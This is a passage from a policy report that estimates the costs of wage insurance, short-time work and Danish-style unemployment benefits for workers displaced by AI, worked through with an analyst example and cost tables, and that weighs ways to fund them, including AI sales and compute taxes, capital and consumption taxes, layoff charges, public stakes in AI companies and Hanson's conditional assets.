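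### Does wage insurance pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues calculated RTAA's cost per eligible worker, whether or not the worker claimed it. They estimated that the government saved $10,818 per eligible worker, slightly over half of it in unemployment benefits. The split in the table comes from their inputs. Eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work, and each quarter of benefits cost about $5,030.

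| Per eligible worker | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance payments | −$2,970 |
| Administration | −$149 |
| Unemployment benefits saved | about +$6,330 |
| Extra income and payroll tax over four years | about +$4,480 |
| Net gain to the government | about +$7,700 |

Eligible workers were also about $4,600 better off on balance, while the government spent less than it would have without the program. The workers lost more in unemployment benefits than they received in subsidies, which left them about $2,700 worse off after tax. But they also earned more. Hyman and colleagues value each extra dollar of take-home pay at 60 cents, because people give up free time to earn it. By that measure, the extra earnings were worth about $7,300.

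The savings on unemployment benefits may not carry over to other workers. TAA could pay benefits for up to three years, and workers just too young for RTAA took almost a year and a half to find a job. Under the usual 26-week limit, many of them would have used up their benefits long before then, so getting them back to work three months sooner would have saved the government little or nothing in benefits.

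Even without any savings on benefits, the extra tax of $4,480 exceeds the program's cost of $3,119 by about $1,360. Excluding payroll tax is reasonable because workers who pay it earn larger pensions. That leaves about $3,200 in income tax, which exceeds the cost by less than $100.

So the claim that wage insurance pays for itself is much weaker for workers on ordinary benefits. With the full savings, RTAA would break even if its true effect were only 29 percent of the estimate, but with tax revenue alone, the effect would have to be at least 70 percent. The study's job search model produced an effect about half as large as the estimate. At that size, the program would cost about $900 per worker after subtracting tax revenue. The surplus would also disappear if recipients took jobs that other people would have filled, and those people lost 30 percent as much work as the recipients gained.

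Other parts of the calculation probably make RTAA look more expensive than it was. The $2,970 figure assumes that everyone who knew about the program, about 53 percent of eligible workers, collected the average payment of $5,600. But only about half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them received wage insurance. If one eligible worker in eight received it, the average cost was about $700. The true figure for the study's sample is probably between the two, because the researchers selected layoffs where they expected many people to claim. The calculation also leaves out savings on training and disability benefits, and any extra tax revenue after the fourth year.

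### One analyst under three schemes

RTAA paid small sums to people who mostly earned modest wages. The following example, created for this report and not taken from any study, shows what the schemes would cost for a professional.

An analyst earning $90,000 loses the job and is offered another at $60,000. RTAA would pay nothing, because the new salary is above its $50,000 limit. A scheme that covered half the gap, with no cap, would pay $15,000 a year, or $30,000 over two years.

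A pay cut of one third is larger than usual, but it is a reasonable assumption if AI has shrunk the analyst's whole occupation. In a 2011 paper for The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan estimated that long-serving displaced workers typically lose 15 to 25 percent of their earnings a year, or about $220,000 over the rest of their careers, and that those who have to change industry or occupation lose much more.

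Suppose the employer instead halves the analyst's hours for a year, which cuts the analyst's gross pay by $45,000. In the earlier German example, the Kurzarbeit allowance came to about 35 percent of the gross pay lost. At that rate, the government would pay about $15,500. The cost could almost double if it also refunded the employer's social insurance contributions for the missing hours, as Germany did in 2020.

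Saving one job this way costs about $31,000 for the year, twice the $15,500 spent on each worker. A firm with half its usual work would otherwise dismiss one of two analysts and keep the other on full hours, so the government has to support both on half hours to save one job.

If the analyst spent nine months out of work on Danish benefits, they would cost about $30,500, based on the ordinary cap of DKK 22,041 a month (about $3,400 at 6.5 kroner to the dollar). Courses and caseworkers would cost extra.

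| Scheme | Public payment | What the analyst has before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance on RTAA's rules | Nothing | $60,000 a year |
| Wage insurance on half the gap, no cap | $30,000 over two years | $75,000 a year for two years, then $60,000 |
| Half-time work for a year | $15,500, or $31,000 per job saved | About $60,500 for the year, then $90,000 if the work returns |
| Danish-style benefits | $30,500 over nine months | About $3,400 a month, then pay from a new job |

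The totals are similar only by coincidence, because of the assumptions used, and the schemes pay for different things. The analyst on short time has by far the best outcome if the work returns, but if it doesn't, the government has spent $31,000 and the analyst still has to find a new job.

Uncapped wage insurance is unlikely to pay for itself for an analyst like this. For each month sooner that the analyst starts the $60,000 job, the government collects about $1,350 in tax, at the 27 percent combined rate used for RTAA. It also saves about $1,700 in unemployment benefits, at RTAA's average rate, if the analyst would still have been drawing them. To recover $30,000, the subsidy would have to get the analyst back to work about ten months sooner, compared with three months under RTAA. If only half of eligible analysts claimed it, the average cost would be $15,000, and the subsidy would still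 have to get them back to work five months sooner.

Wage insurance could still make sense for professionals, but a generous version should be judged mainly as compensation for lost pay, with a faster return to work as a secondary benefit.

### One million and five million people

The table gives the cost of each scheme at scale if everyone who loses a job is in the analyst's position and each scheme operates alone. Under wage insurance, everyone takes a lower-paid job and collects the subsidy for two years. The short-time work figures are the cost of saving one million or five million jobs for a year. Each block changes one assumption.

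| Scheme and assumption | One million people | Five million people |
|---|---|---|
| **Wage insurance** | | |
| Pay falls by a fifth | $18 billion | $90 billion |
| Pay falls by a third | $30 billion | $150 billion |
| Pay falls by half | $45 billion | $225 billion |
| **Danish-style benefits** | | |
| Four and a half months without work | $15 billion | $76 billion |
| Nine months | $31 billion | $153 billion |
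| Eighteen months | $61 billion | $305 billion |
| **Short-time work** | | |
| Every dollar goes to jobs at risk | $31 billion | $155 billion |
| Half the money is a windfall | $62 billion | $310 billion |
| Windfall as large as in Germany in 2020 | $255 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The total depends most on windfall, the share of money that goes to jobs that would have survived anyway, because a higher share means the government supports more people for each job it saves. The last row uses an estimate by Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, that Kurzarbeit saved about 450,000 jobs in 2020 while supporting hours equal to 3.7 million full-time jobs, or about eight supported jobs for every one saved. Germany had loosened its rules in a hurry that year, so a well-run scheme should need to support fewer jobs for each one saved, but AI would also make it hard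 to tell which jobs were at risk.

The time people spend out of work has the second-largest effect on cost. Doubling it doubles the cost of Danish-style benefits, and a long search also adds to the cost of any country's unemployment insurance. The size of the pay cut matters least of the three, but wage insurance still costs two and a half times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. The 2005 Brookings plan, which was expected to cost $3.5 billion a year in total, limited each worker's payments to $10,000 a year. With that limit, wage insurance would cost no more than $20 billion per million people, however far their pay fell.

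The cost also depends on the workers' old salaries, though much less for the Danish-style benefit. If the displaced workers had earned $45,000 instead of $90,000, wage insurance and short-time work would cost half as much. The Danish-style benefit would cost about $28,000 per person instead of $30,500, because its cap already limits payments to people on high salaries.

Displacing five million people would probably cost more than five times as much as displacing one million, because they would compete for the same jobs. If the government paid Danish-style benefits during the job search and wage insurance afterwards, the combined cost would be about $60,500 for each person who spent nine months out of work and then took a one-third pay cut, or $303 billion for five million people. If competition for jobs doubled the time out of work and raised the pay cut to one half, the cost would rise to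 $106,000 per person, or $530 billion in total.

These totals are large, but governments have spent as much before. The middle estimate for five million people is about $150 billion per scheme, or around half a percent of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces in a year.

### What governments have spent

Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, cost €4.6 billion during the 2009 financial crisis and €22.1 billion in the first year of the pandemic, 2020, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Finanzentwicklung in der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (2021). The agency had budgeted about €0.3 billion for 2020. Refunds of social insurance contributions made up €9.5 billion of the 2020 total, so a large part of the increase covered employers' costs rather than workers' wages.

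The IMF (2020) estimated that Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme accounted for only about a third of the fall in working time per employee in 2009. The rest came from other adjustments by employers and workers, such as running down banked hours and leave, which cost the public far less.

Kurzarbeit is cheap per person but can be expensive per job saved, because most people on it would have kept their jobs anyway. In 2020 it supported 8.75 million people at an average of about €2,500 each, while unemployment benefits cost about €20,400 per recipient over a full year. Kagerl's estimate of the number of jobs saved implies a cost of about €49,000 per job, with a margin of error from €36,000 to €80,000.

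The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German unions, gives a much higher count in *Kurzarbeit rettet über zwei Millionen* (2021). It reported that Kurzarbeit secured 2.2 million jobs in 2020 and 330,000 in 2009, which works out at about €10,000 and €14,000 per job respectively. Kagerl compared employers that used the scheme with similar ones that didn't, and acknowledges that this misses any jobs saved because Kurzarbeit steadied the whole economy. The true cost could therefore be lower than €49,000, though I find it hard to believe it was as low as €10,000.

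There is direct evidence that some spending on short-time work is wasted. About 20 percent of firms whose revenue held steady or grew in 2020 used Kurzarbeit, as did 10 percent of firms that reported no harm from the pandemic. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz put some employees on short time because of supply problems while earning billions in profit. The company followed the rules, but it had agreed with its works council not to lay anyone off until 2029, so the money is very unlikely to have saved any jobs.

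Kurzarbeit often saved jobs for only a short time. Employment at firms using it was 3 to 4 percent higher than at comparable firms in 2020, but most of the difference disappeared the next year. Many of the people who then left went straight to another employer, so workers lost less than this drop implies. For the budget, however, €49,000 paid for something closer to one extra year in a job than a permanent job.

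Cahuc and colleagues found that short-time work in France in 2009 cost 45 percent of a year's labor costs for each job saved, or about €17,000. In the hardest-hit firms it cost only €2,700, so a government that could reliably identify those firms would save most of the money.

During the pandemic, the US government lent small businesses roughly $800 billion through its Paycheck Protection Program and expected to forgive almost all of it. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that keeping one person in a job for a year cost between $169,000 and $258,000. *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (2022), by the same team, put this at 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings. Only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business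 owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers.

Part of the reason was speed, as the program reached nearly every small business within two months. Eventually, 94 percent of them got at least one loan. The researchers blame the lack of an administrative system, like those in other rich countries, that could have identified the firms in distress. A tax credit for employers that keep workers despite AI would start with the same problem.

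| Program | Approximate public cost per job |
|---|---|
| RTAA | $10,000 per extra year of work, before any savings |
| Kurzarbeit, 2009 | €14,000 on the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's count |
| French short-time work, 2009 | €17,000, or €2,700 in the hardest-hit firms |
| Kurzarbeit, 2020 | €10,000 on the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's count, €49,000 on Kagerl's |
| Paycheck Protection Program | $169,000 to $258,000 per year of employment |

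The RTAA figure is the $3,119 cost per eligible worker divided by the extra time in work, a little under a third of a year. It is the lowest in the table apart from the best French case, but the program was small, paying out about $170 million in total between 2009 and 2021, and its recipients probably crowded out few other workers.

TAA as a whole cost much more per person. It spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each, mostly on training and extended unemployment benefits. That is close to the cost of the analyst's nine months on Danish-style benefits. American help for displaced workers has reached few people, but it has not been cheap per person.

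Denmark spends heavily in good years as well as bad. It spends a little over 0.6 percent of GDP on active labor market policy and roughly the same on income support, excluding programs for people with disabilities or poor health, so a country that copied only the benefits would spend about half as much. An economy the size of the United States would need about $380 billion a year to match Danish spending on both, more than twice the middle estimate for supporting five million displaced analysts. The United States spends 0.06 percent of GDP, or about $18 billion a year, on active programs.

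Insurance funds can also run out faster than governments expect. Germany's employment agency built up its reserve from €2.4 billion in 2013 to €25.8 billion at the end of 2019. During the pandemic in 2020, unemployment rose by only about 430,000, but the agency spent the €19.9 billion of its reserve that it could access and still needed €6.9 billion from the federal government. It expected to have no general reserve left from 2022.

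## Paying for the schemes from the gains of AI

Payroll contributions filled the reserve that Germany's employment agency ran down in 2020, and they fund most insurance against job loss elsewhere. They raise less when fewer people work, and they don't tax the extra profit a company makes by employing fewer workers. If AI moves income from wages to profits, governments will need other sources of money for these schemes.

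### How payroll funding shrinks

American unemployment insurance has this weakness in an extreme form, because the federal tax and Florida's apply only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay and so raise about as much from a low-paid job as from a high-paid one. If employers under Florida's rules cut a million jobs, contributions would fall by at most $420 million a year. Paying a million displaced analysts Danish-style benefits for nine months would cost about $31 billion. States then have to collect much of the difference from employers that still have staff, which raises the cost of employing people while software gets cheaper.

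The rest of the federal budget also depends on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put payroll taxes at about 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income tax at about 49 percent, with only a fifth of the income tax coming from business and investment income.

A 30 percent tax on all pay raises 16 percent of output if the labor share (the part of income that goes to wages and benefits) is 53 percent. If the labor share falls to 40 percent, the same tax raises 12 percent, and the government would have to increase the rate to 40 percent to make up the loss. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, prove more generally that as the labor share approaches zero, so does the maximum share of output that any tax on labor can raise.

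Payroll tax revenue can fall even if total pay doesn't. The 12.4 percent Social Security tax stops at an annual earnings cap, so if $10,000 of pay moves from a claims handler to an executive who already earns more than the cap, Social Security loses $1,240.

Contributions still have one political advantage. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that Social Security is protected because voters think workers have earned it by paying in. They suggest funding wage insurance the same way, because the insurance gives some people more than colleagues on the same wage, which looks fairer if everyone has contributed.

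### How much of the gain is visible

American nonfarm businesses paid 53.0 percent of their output as wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year, while hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0 percent. The bureau plans to revise these preliminary figures on December 8.

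AI's contribution is hard to find in the data on productivity and the labor share. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. The labor share was falling long before ChatGPT was released.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in nonfarm businesses over the coming decade. In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $22 billion of extra output in the first year. The federal government might collect $5 billion of it, and about $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Neither amount would cover the roughly $150 billion cost of supporting five million displaced analysts under any one of the schemes.

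Dynan and colleagues estimated how faster growth would change federal debt over 30 years in four scenarios, assuming Congress left its policies alone. Without the extra growth, the CBO expects debt to rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
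| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136 percent |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126 percent |
| Jobs lost, new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | 126 percent |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 percent |

In the last scenario the economy gains twice as much as in the two before it, yet the debt ends up the same. Dynan and colleagues assume that the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, but only about 15 percent on the income AI brings to owners of capital. The 15 percent combines a 10 percent rate on new investments that earn an ordinary return with a 28 percent rate on existing assets and unusually high profits, minus an allowance for evasion. If the gains went to both pay and capital income, debt would fall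 to about 81 percent of GDP.

Each percentage point fall in the labor share moves about $230 billion a year from workers to owners, which could cost the government up to $25 billion at the same rates.

The improvement in the first three scenarios is also less useful than it looks. In the first, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue. Retirees' benefits, for example, would fall behind workers' incomes. Congress has usually let most spending keep up with the economy, and if it did so again, much of the gain would not be available for displaced workers.

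### What it would take to raise $150 billion

The table shows what each option would require to raise $150 billion in a year. It ignores the sales, investment or layoffs that each tax would discourage, so the true requirements would be higher.

| Source of money | What it would take | Who would probably bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent tax on AI sales | $5 trillion of taxable sales | Mainly AI's business customers and the people who buy from them |
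| Tax on data centers' electricity | 85 times the rate in a current House bill | Data center operators, then users of AI |
| Corporate income tax | A rate of about 32 percent instead of 21 percent | Shareholders, and workers if companies invest less |
| Broad consumption tax | 1.5 percent on half of household spending | Everyone who spends, including retirees |
| Charge on layoffs | About $7,000 for every layoff, at the current rate of about 1.7 million a month | Employers, then workers through lower pay or fewer openings |
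| Public investment fund | $3.75 trillion of assets, with 4 percent paid out each year | Current shareholders if the government takes the shares, taxpayers if it buys them |

### Taxing AI sales

Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on August 6. It would tax AI companies on either the value of the tokens they process (the small units of text used to measure usage) or their revenue from AI, whichever produced the higher tax. Casar wants both measures so that companies can't avoid the tax by redefining a token.

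PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, gives the starting rates as 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on sales. The rates rise when unemployment, including people who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs, exceeds 5 percent.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, such as child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training, but none would pay for wage insurance or unemployment benefits. Casar compared relying on training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic" in a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog.

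The idea has some support in the industry. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from using AI models, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo would accept a 10 percent tax on tokens.

AI companies would probably pass much of the tax on to their customers. Any part they couldn't pass on might be a heavy burden, because companies owe a tax on sales whatever their costs. A company with $100 of sales and $90 of costs makes $10, so a 3 percent tax takes 30 percent of its profit. If its costs are $98, the tax is more than its profit.

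Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the tax's aim of slowing the use of AI conflicts with its aim of raising money. If it slows the use of AI a lot, there is little left to tax. They would rather tax capital income. Casar replies that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from this tax would grow as AI replaced more people.

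That is a reasonable case for the tax but a weaker one for the trigger. Unemployment was at 5 percent or higher for more than seven years after the 2008 crisis, and under this bill AI companies would have paid the higher rate throughout for a slump they hadn't caused.

The bill also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company using such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Firms could otherwise avoid the tax by running their own models, but the rule would require tax officials to decide whether software had replaced people. Investigators would face the same problem with a benefit limited to people who lost their jobs to AI.

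### Taxing computing power and the digital sector

A tax on computing power is easier to collect because data centers are large and can't move once built. But companies can build new ones elsewhere, and Gordon and Patel add that the revenue would shrink as companies learned to train models with less computing. The free-market Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that governments use this kind of tax to discourage harmful products, and that computing isn't one.

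The proposals in Congress would raise little. Representative Andrea Salinas wants data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity to pay one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy). Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop companies from deducting the full cost of equipment for AI data centers in the year they buy it. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson) estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

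Most of that revenue is money the government would have received later anyway. A company that spends $100 million on servers would still deduct the full amount, but over several years, so it would pay more tax at first and less afterwards. Annual revenue from the change therefore falls from $6.9 billion in 2027 to a loss of $1.1 billion in 2036.

Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a similar rule, along with a tax on data center operators' total receipts. The rate has not been set but would be in the low single digits. Wyden wants some of the money to help people harmed by AI, which makes the tax the closest match in Congress to the schemes discussed here.

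Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI only when the final customer buys it. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a factory would pay none on the AI that runs its machines. This avoids taxing the same work several times as it passes from one firm to the next. It would also leave untaxed most of the AI that displaces people, because that AI is a business input, like an insurer's claims software.

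Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and exempting business use would benefit AI companies. But the argument for the exemption follows from standard tax theory. The exemption also matters less if a general consumption tax applies to everything else, because households then pay tax on their insurance policies regardless of how the insurer handles claims.

### Taxing capital income or consumption

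Taxing capital income more heavily would reach AI's gains wherever they appeared, including at a bank or retailer that used AI to cut its costs. In the United States, the simplest changes would be raising rates on corporate profits and top incomes, and ending the rule that wipes out income tax on an asset's past gains when the owner dies. If a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion and the founder's children inherit them, nobody ever pays income tax on the $999 million gain.

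The main objection is that higher taxes on capital discourage investment and may send it abroad. Economists separate the normal return, which investors need in order to invest, from rent, which is anything above it. If investors need 8 percent to build a data center and it earns 20 percent, a tax on the other 12 points leaves the project worth building. But rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk. If nine AI companies in ten fail, the survivor has to earn a great deal to make investing in all ten worthwhile.

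Lautz and colleagues think existing taxes on profits and capital gains will capture unusually high returns from AI. Judging by the 15 percent rate in Dynan and colleagues' calculation, those taxes would capture rather little.

A consumption tax avoids some of these problems because it doesn't reduce the reward for saving. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the consumption tax rate is τ, the equivalent rate on both is

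τ / (1 + τ)

With a 25 percent consumption tax, $100 buys goods that cost $80 before tax. A 20 percent tax on the $100 would have the same effect. The owner of an AI fortune therefore pays the consumption tax too, but only when they spend the money. Someone who has $10 billion and spends $10 million a year might never spend most of it.

A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor households because they spend nearly everything they earn, and displaced workers living on savings would pay it too. A flat payment to everyone can offset this. If the tax is 5 percent and each person gets $1,500 a year, anyone who spends less than $30,000 comes out ahead, but the payments use up much of the revenue.

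### Charging employers for layoffs

A charge on each layoff would make employers pay part of the cost they impose on workers. Experience rating already does this in a small way. Under Florida's cap on taxable pay, an employer with 1,000 staff earning $60,000 each pays at most $378,000 a year in unemployment insurance tax. If the top tax rate applied to all of their pay, the maximum would be $3.24 million.

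Higher contributions make it more expensive to employ people, and a firm pays less in contributions when it shrinks. A one-time charge for each dismissal avoids both problems, but employers would hire more cautiously because they might later have to pay to dismiss the people they took on. That would hurt young people most, and the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is that young people have fewer openings. A firm that left junior jobs unfilled would pay nothing, and neither would a new company that used AI from the start and never hired a large staff. The charge makes more sense as a way to pay for short-time work or benefits for established staff than as a way to tax AI.

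### Public stakes in AI companies

The largest proposed transfer is in Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in the companies through shares. For every $1 trillion the companies were worth, the public would hold $500 billion, and a fund paying out 4 percent a year could spend $20 billion annually. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders that month and agreed that the public should have a stake, though not necessarily one of 50 percent.

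In theory, a surprise tax on existing wealth causes no loss of efficiency, because the investment has already been made. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical, since investors would expect the government to do it again. The bill also names three companies, while much of the gain could go to firms that use AI well but don't develop it.

Buying shares avoids the threat of seizure, but the price already includes the profits that investors expect, so the government would gain only if AI profits exceeded those expectations. If it borrowed to buy the shares, it would be betting taxpayers' money on the stock market.

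Dynan and colleagues see reasons to prefer government shareholdings to taxes. Companies work hard to reduce their tax bills but want to pay their owners, and a future Congress would find it harder to give away a stake than to cut a tax rate. Dynan and colleagues also list decisions that could go badly, such as whether the fund holding the shares buys into private companies and whether politicians may use its votes to influence how firms behave.

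Companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. Such promises cost companies nothing until the profits appear, but governments can't budget around them because they are voluntary.

### When a tax on machines makes sense

The usual advice is not to tax the tools that businesses use. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax what people buy should generally avoid taxes that change how goods and services are produced. Suppose software can settle an insurance claim for $8 and a person can do it for $9. A $2 tax on the software raises its cost to $10, so the insurer uses the person. The country spends $9 on work that could have been done for $8, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

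Several economists have found cases where taxing robots is justified to help displaced workers. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modeled an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and older workers can't switch to other work. In their model, the government can't direct payments to those workers because it sees only people's income, not their occupation. Taxing robots raises pay in routine jobs, which justifies some loss of efficiency while these workers are still in the labor force. Once they have retired, the best tax is zero, because younger people have chosen other occupations.

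Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels to calculate how large a tax on robots should be. They found that a tax of a few percent at most was justified, and that the best rate may fall as automation spreads. A tax that small would raise far too little to pay for these schemes.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's argument depends on workers being unable to borrow while they look for new work. Suppose software would save an insurer $10,000 a year, and the claims handler it replaces would lose $20,000 while retraining. If the insurer waits a year while the handler trains, it gives up $10,000 and the handler avoids losing $20,000. The insurer has no reason to wait, because it doesn't bear the handler's loss. A temporary tax of a little over $10,000 would make it wait, but a permanent one would only keep the handler in a job that software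 does more cheaply.

This case is weaker if the handler has good insurance, since benefits and wage insurance would cover some of the loss without delaying the software. It also assumes the handler will use the extra year to retrain. Few people on short-time work in Germany took courses, which suggests that many handlers wouldn't retrain.

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo gave a different reason for taxing automation. They estimated that the United States taxes labor much more heavily than equipment and software, so firms automate some jobs that people could do about as cheaply. They also estimated that rebalancing the two tax rates would raise employment by about 4 percent. They prefer this to a tax on automation, which they suggest for governments that can't change those rates.

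The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low taxes on investment, replies that the tax code doesn't favor automation, because firms can deduct wages in full and have often had to spread deductions for equipment over years. But companies can now write off most equipment at once, and the CBO puts the tax on an ordinary new equipment investment at about 6 percent. Payroll taxes add roughly 15 percent to the cost of employing someone, before income tax. On these figures, the tax code does favor automation, as Acemoglu and colleagues argue, and cutting payroll taxes would correct this more directly than a tax on AI.

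### Which tax base, and when

In the first of two steps that Korinek and Lockwood expect, AI takes over more work but people still do the spending, and governments should move the main tax burden from pay to consumption. Taxes on ordinary returns to capital would supplement a consumption tax if it proved hard to collect. Taxes on rents from land, radio spectrum or unique data would become more valuable in both steps.

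The second step would come only if AI systems ran businesses on their own and reinvested nearly everything they earned, leaving little for people to consume. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, much as a forester decides how many trees to cut each year. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals people's discount rate, which measures how strongly they prefer having things now to having them later. Economists often put it at around 4 percent. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on computing hardware and robots today, but such taxes would make sense at that point.

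This order would help little with a wave of job losses in the next few years. The United States would need years to set up a national consumption tax, and most of its tax revenue still comes from labor. Korinek and Lockwood recommend improving consumption taxes now so that governments can rely on them later. European governments already have a value-added tax (VAT) and could raise its rate within months.

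### Bills that arrive before the profits

Governments must start paying unemployment benefits within weeks of a layoff, but the profits from replacing workers can take years to become taxable. A company that earns $20 billion and spends $30 billion on data centers can deduct all $30 billion if it all qualifies, and pay no corporate income tax that year. It can also deduct the remaining $10 billion from later profits. Its share price may double, but its owners owe no tax on that gain until they sell.

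Goldman Sachs expects a few large American technology companies to invest $581 billion in 2026, so their deductions for investment are large. The main practical advantage of a tax on sales is that it would collect money straight away, even from companies that are losing money, but taxing those companies is also its main drawback.

Governments can borrow to cover the gap. If displacement cost $150 billion, borrowing the full amount at 4 percent would add $6 billion a year in interest. Anthropic calls borrowing textbook policy for a sudden rise in unemployment but says a lasting rise needs lasting revenue. It warns that the United States may already have large deficits and recent inflation when unemployment rises. Faster growth would also raise borrowing costs, since the CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does.

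US states already borrow from the federal government when their unemployment funds run out. If a state doesn't repay within about two years, its employers start to lose part of their federal tax credit. This raises the cost of employing people after a slump, when firms should be hiring. A better rule for job loss from AI would let states repay from general revenue or from a tax on capital income.

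### Gains that land in another country

Workers who lose their jobs to AI may live in a different country from the AI's owners. If a Danish translation agency replaces half its staff with an American company's software, much of the profit goes to the software company, and Denmark can tax little of it. Denmark can still tax the agency's profit and charge VAT when Danish households buy translations.

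Countries charge VAT based on where the customer is, so they can collect it wherever the software runs. A company can avoid a tax on data centers by building them in another country, while still selling to the same customers. Korinek and Lockwood want the countries where AI companies are based to lead an agreement on common rules for digital taxes, though those countries have the least to gain.

Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that in Windfall Trust's worst case, job displacement from AI would cut developed countries' tax revenue by 15 percent. A country with no large AI companies could protect itself by owning shares in foreign ones, because the shares pay out wherever the profits arise.

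### A fund built up in advance

A government that put $30 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of American GDP, into a fund earning 4 percent would have about $360 billion after ten years. If the job losses came after three years, it would have only $94 billion.

The fund's choice of assets also matters. Buying government bonds would simply reduce the national debt, while company shares should be worth most if AI raises profits at the expense of pay. Korinek and Lockwood regard owning shares as insurance, because the returns stay modest if AI disappoints and grow if it transforms the economy. The risk is that layoffs and a stock market crash could happen together, as they did in 2008.

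Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with small stock purchases, or setting a rule that purchases begin once capital's share of income passes a chosen level. Waiting saves money if the gains from AI are disappointing, but stock prices would already have risen by the time that level was reached.

Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, want governments to help people with little wealth acquire financial assets of their own. In countries where households already save a lot, they would let people withdraw some of their long-term savings early, perhaps a third, but only after the government declared a prolonged unemployment crisis. Early withdrawal would help people who have had time to save, but a 25-year-old who can't find a first job would have little to withdraw.

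### Hanson's assets that pay out if machines take most jobs

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, has proposed insurance that needs neither taxes nor an insurance company. It starts with a precise event, for example that the share of people working or looking for work falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years, before a set date. A bank then buys a share in a global fund of stocks, bonds and property, and splits it into two claims. One becomes the whole share if the event happens, and the other becomes the whole share if it doesn't. Together they always equal one share, so

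price of the share = price of "if it happens" + price of "if it doesn't"

Suppose the share costs $100 and the first claim sells for $3. A worker who spends $300 gets 100 claims, which turn into 100 shares if machines take most jobs. If not, the worker loses the $300. An investor who buys the other claim for $97 gets a $100 share if the event never happens. The bank takes no risk and can't run out of money, because it already holds the share. The $3 price gives a rough market estimate of how likely the event is.

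This design avoids the adverse selection that stops insurers from covering job loss, because workers cannot predict a worldwide collapse in employment any better than investors can. The insurance would still pay out if the gains from AI went abroad, since its assets come from many countries. Hanson warns that planning to tax some local citizens to support others can fail badly in that case.

Hanson puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 percent annual risk of losing it at about $300 a year. But that covers only one year's pay. Someone with 20 years until retirement who would never work again would need $600,000, and insuring that amount would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. The people with the least savings would probably buy the least insurance.

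The event is also so extreme that the insurance would pay nothing in most of the situations these schemes address. If AI displaced five million professionals over two years, the participation rate would fall by a couple of points at most. The bank could sell claims on a smaller event, such as employment in claims handling falling by half, but workers in that occupation would know more about the risk than investors, so adverse selection would return.

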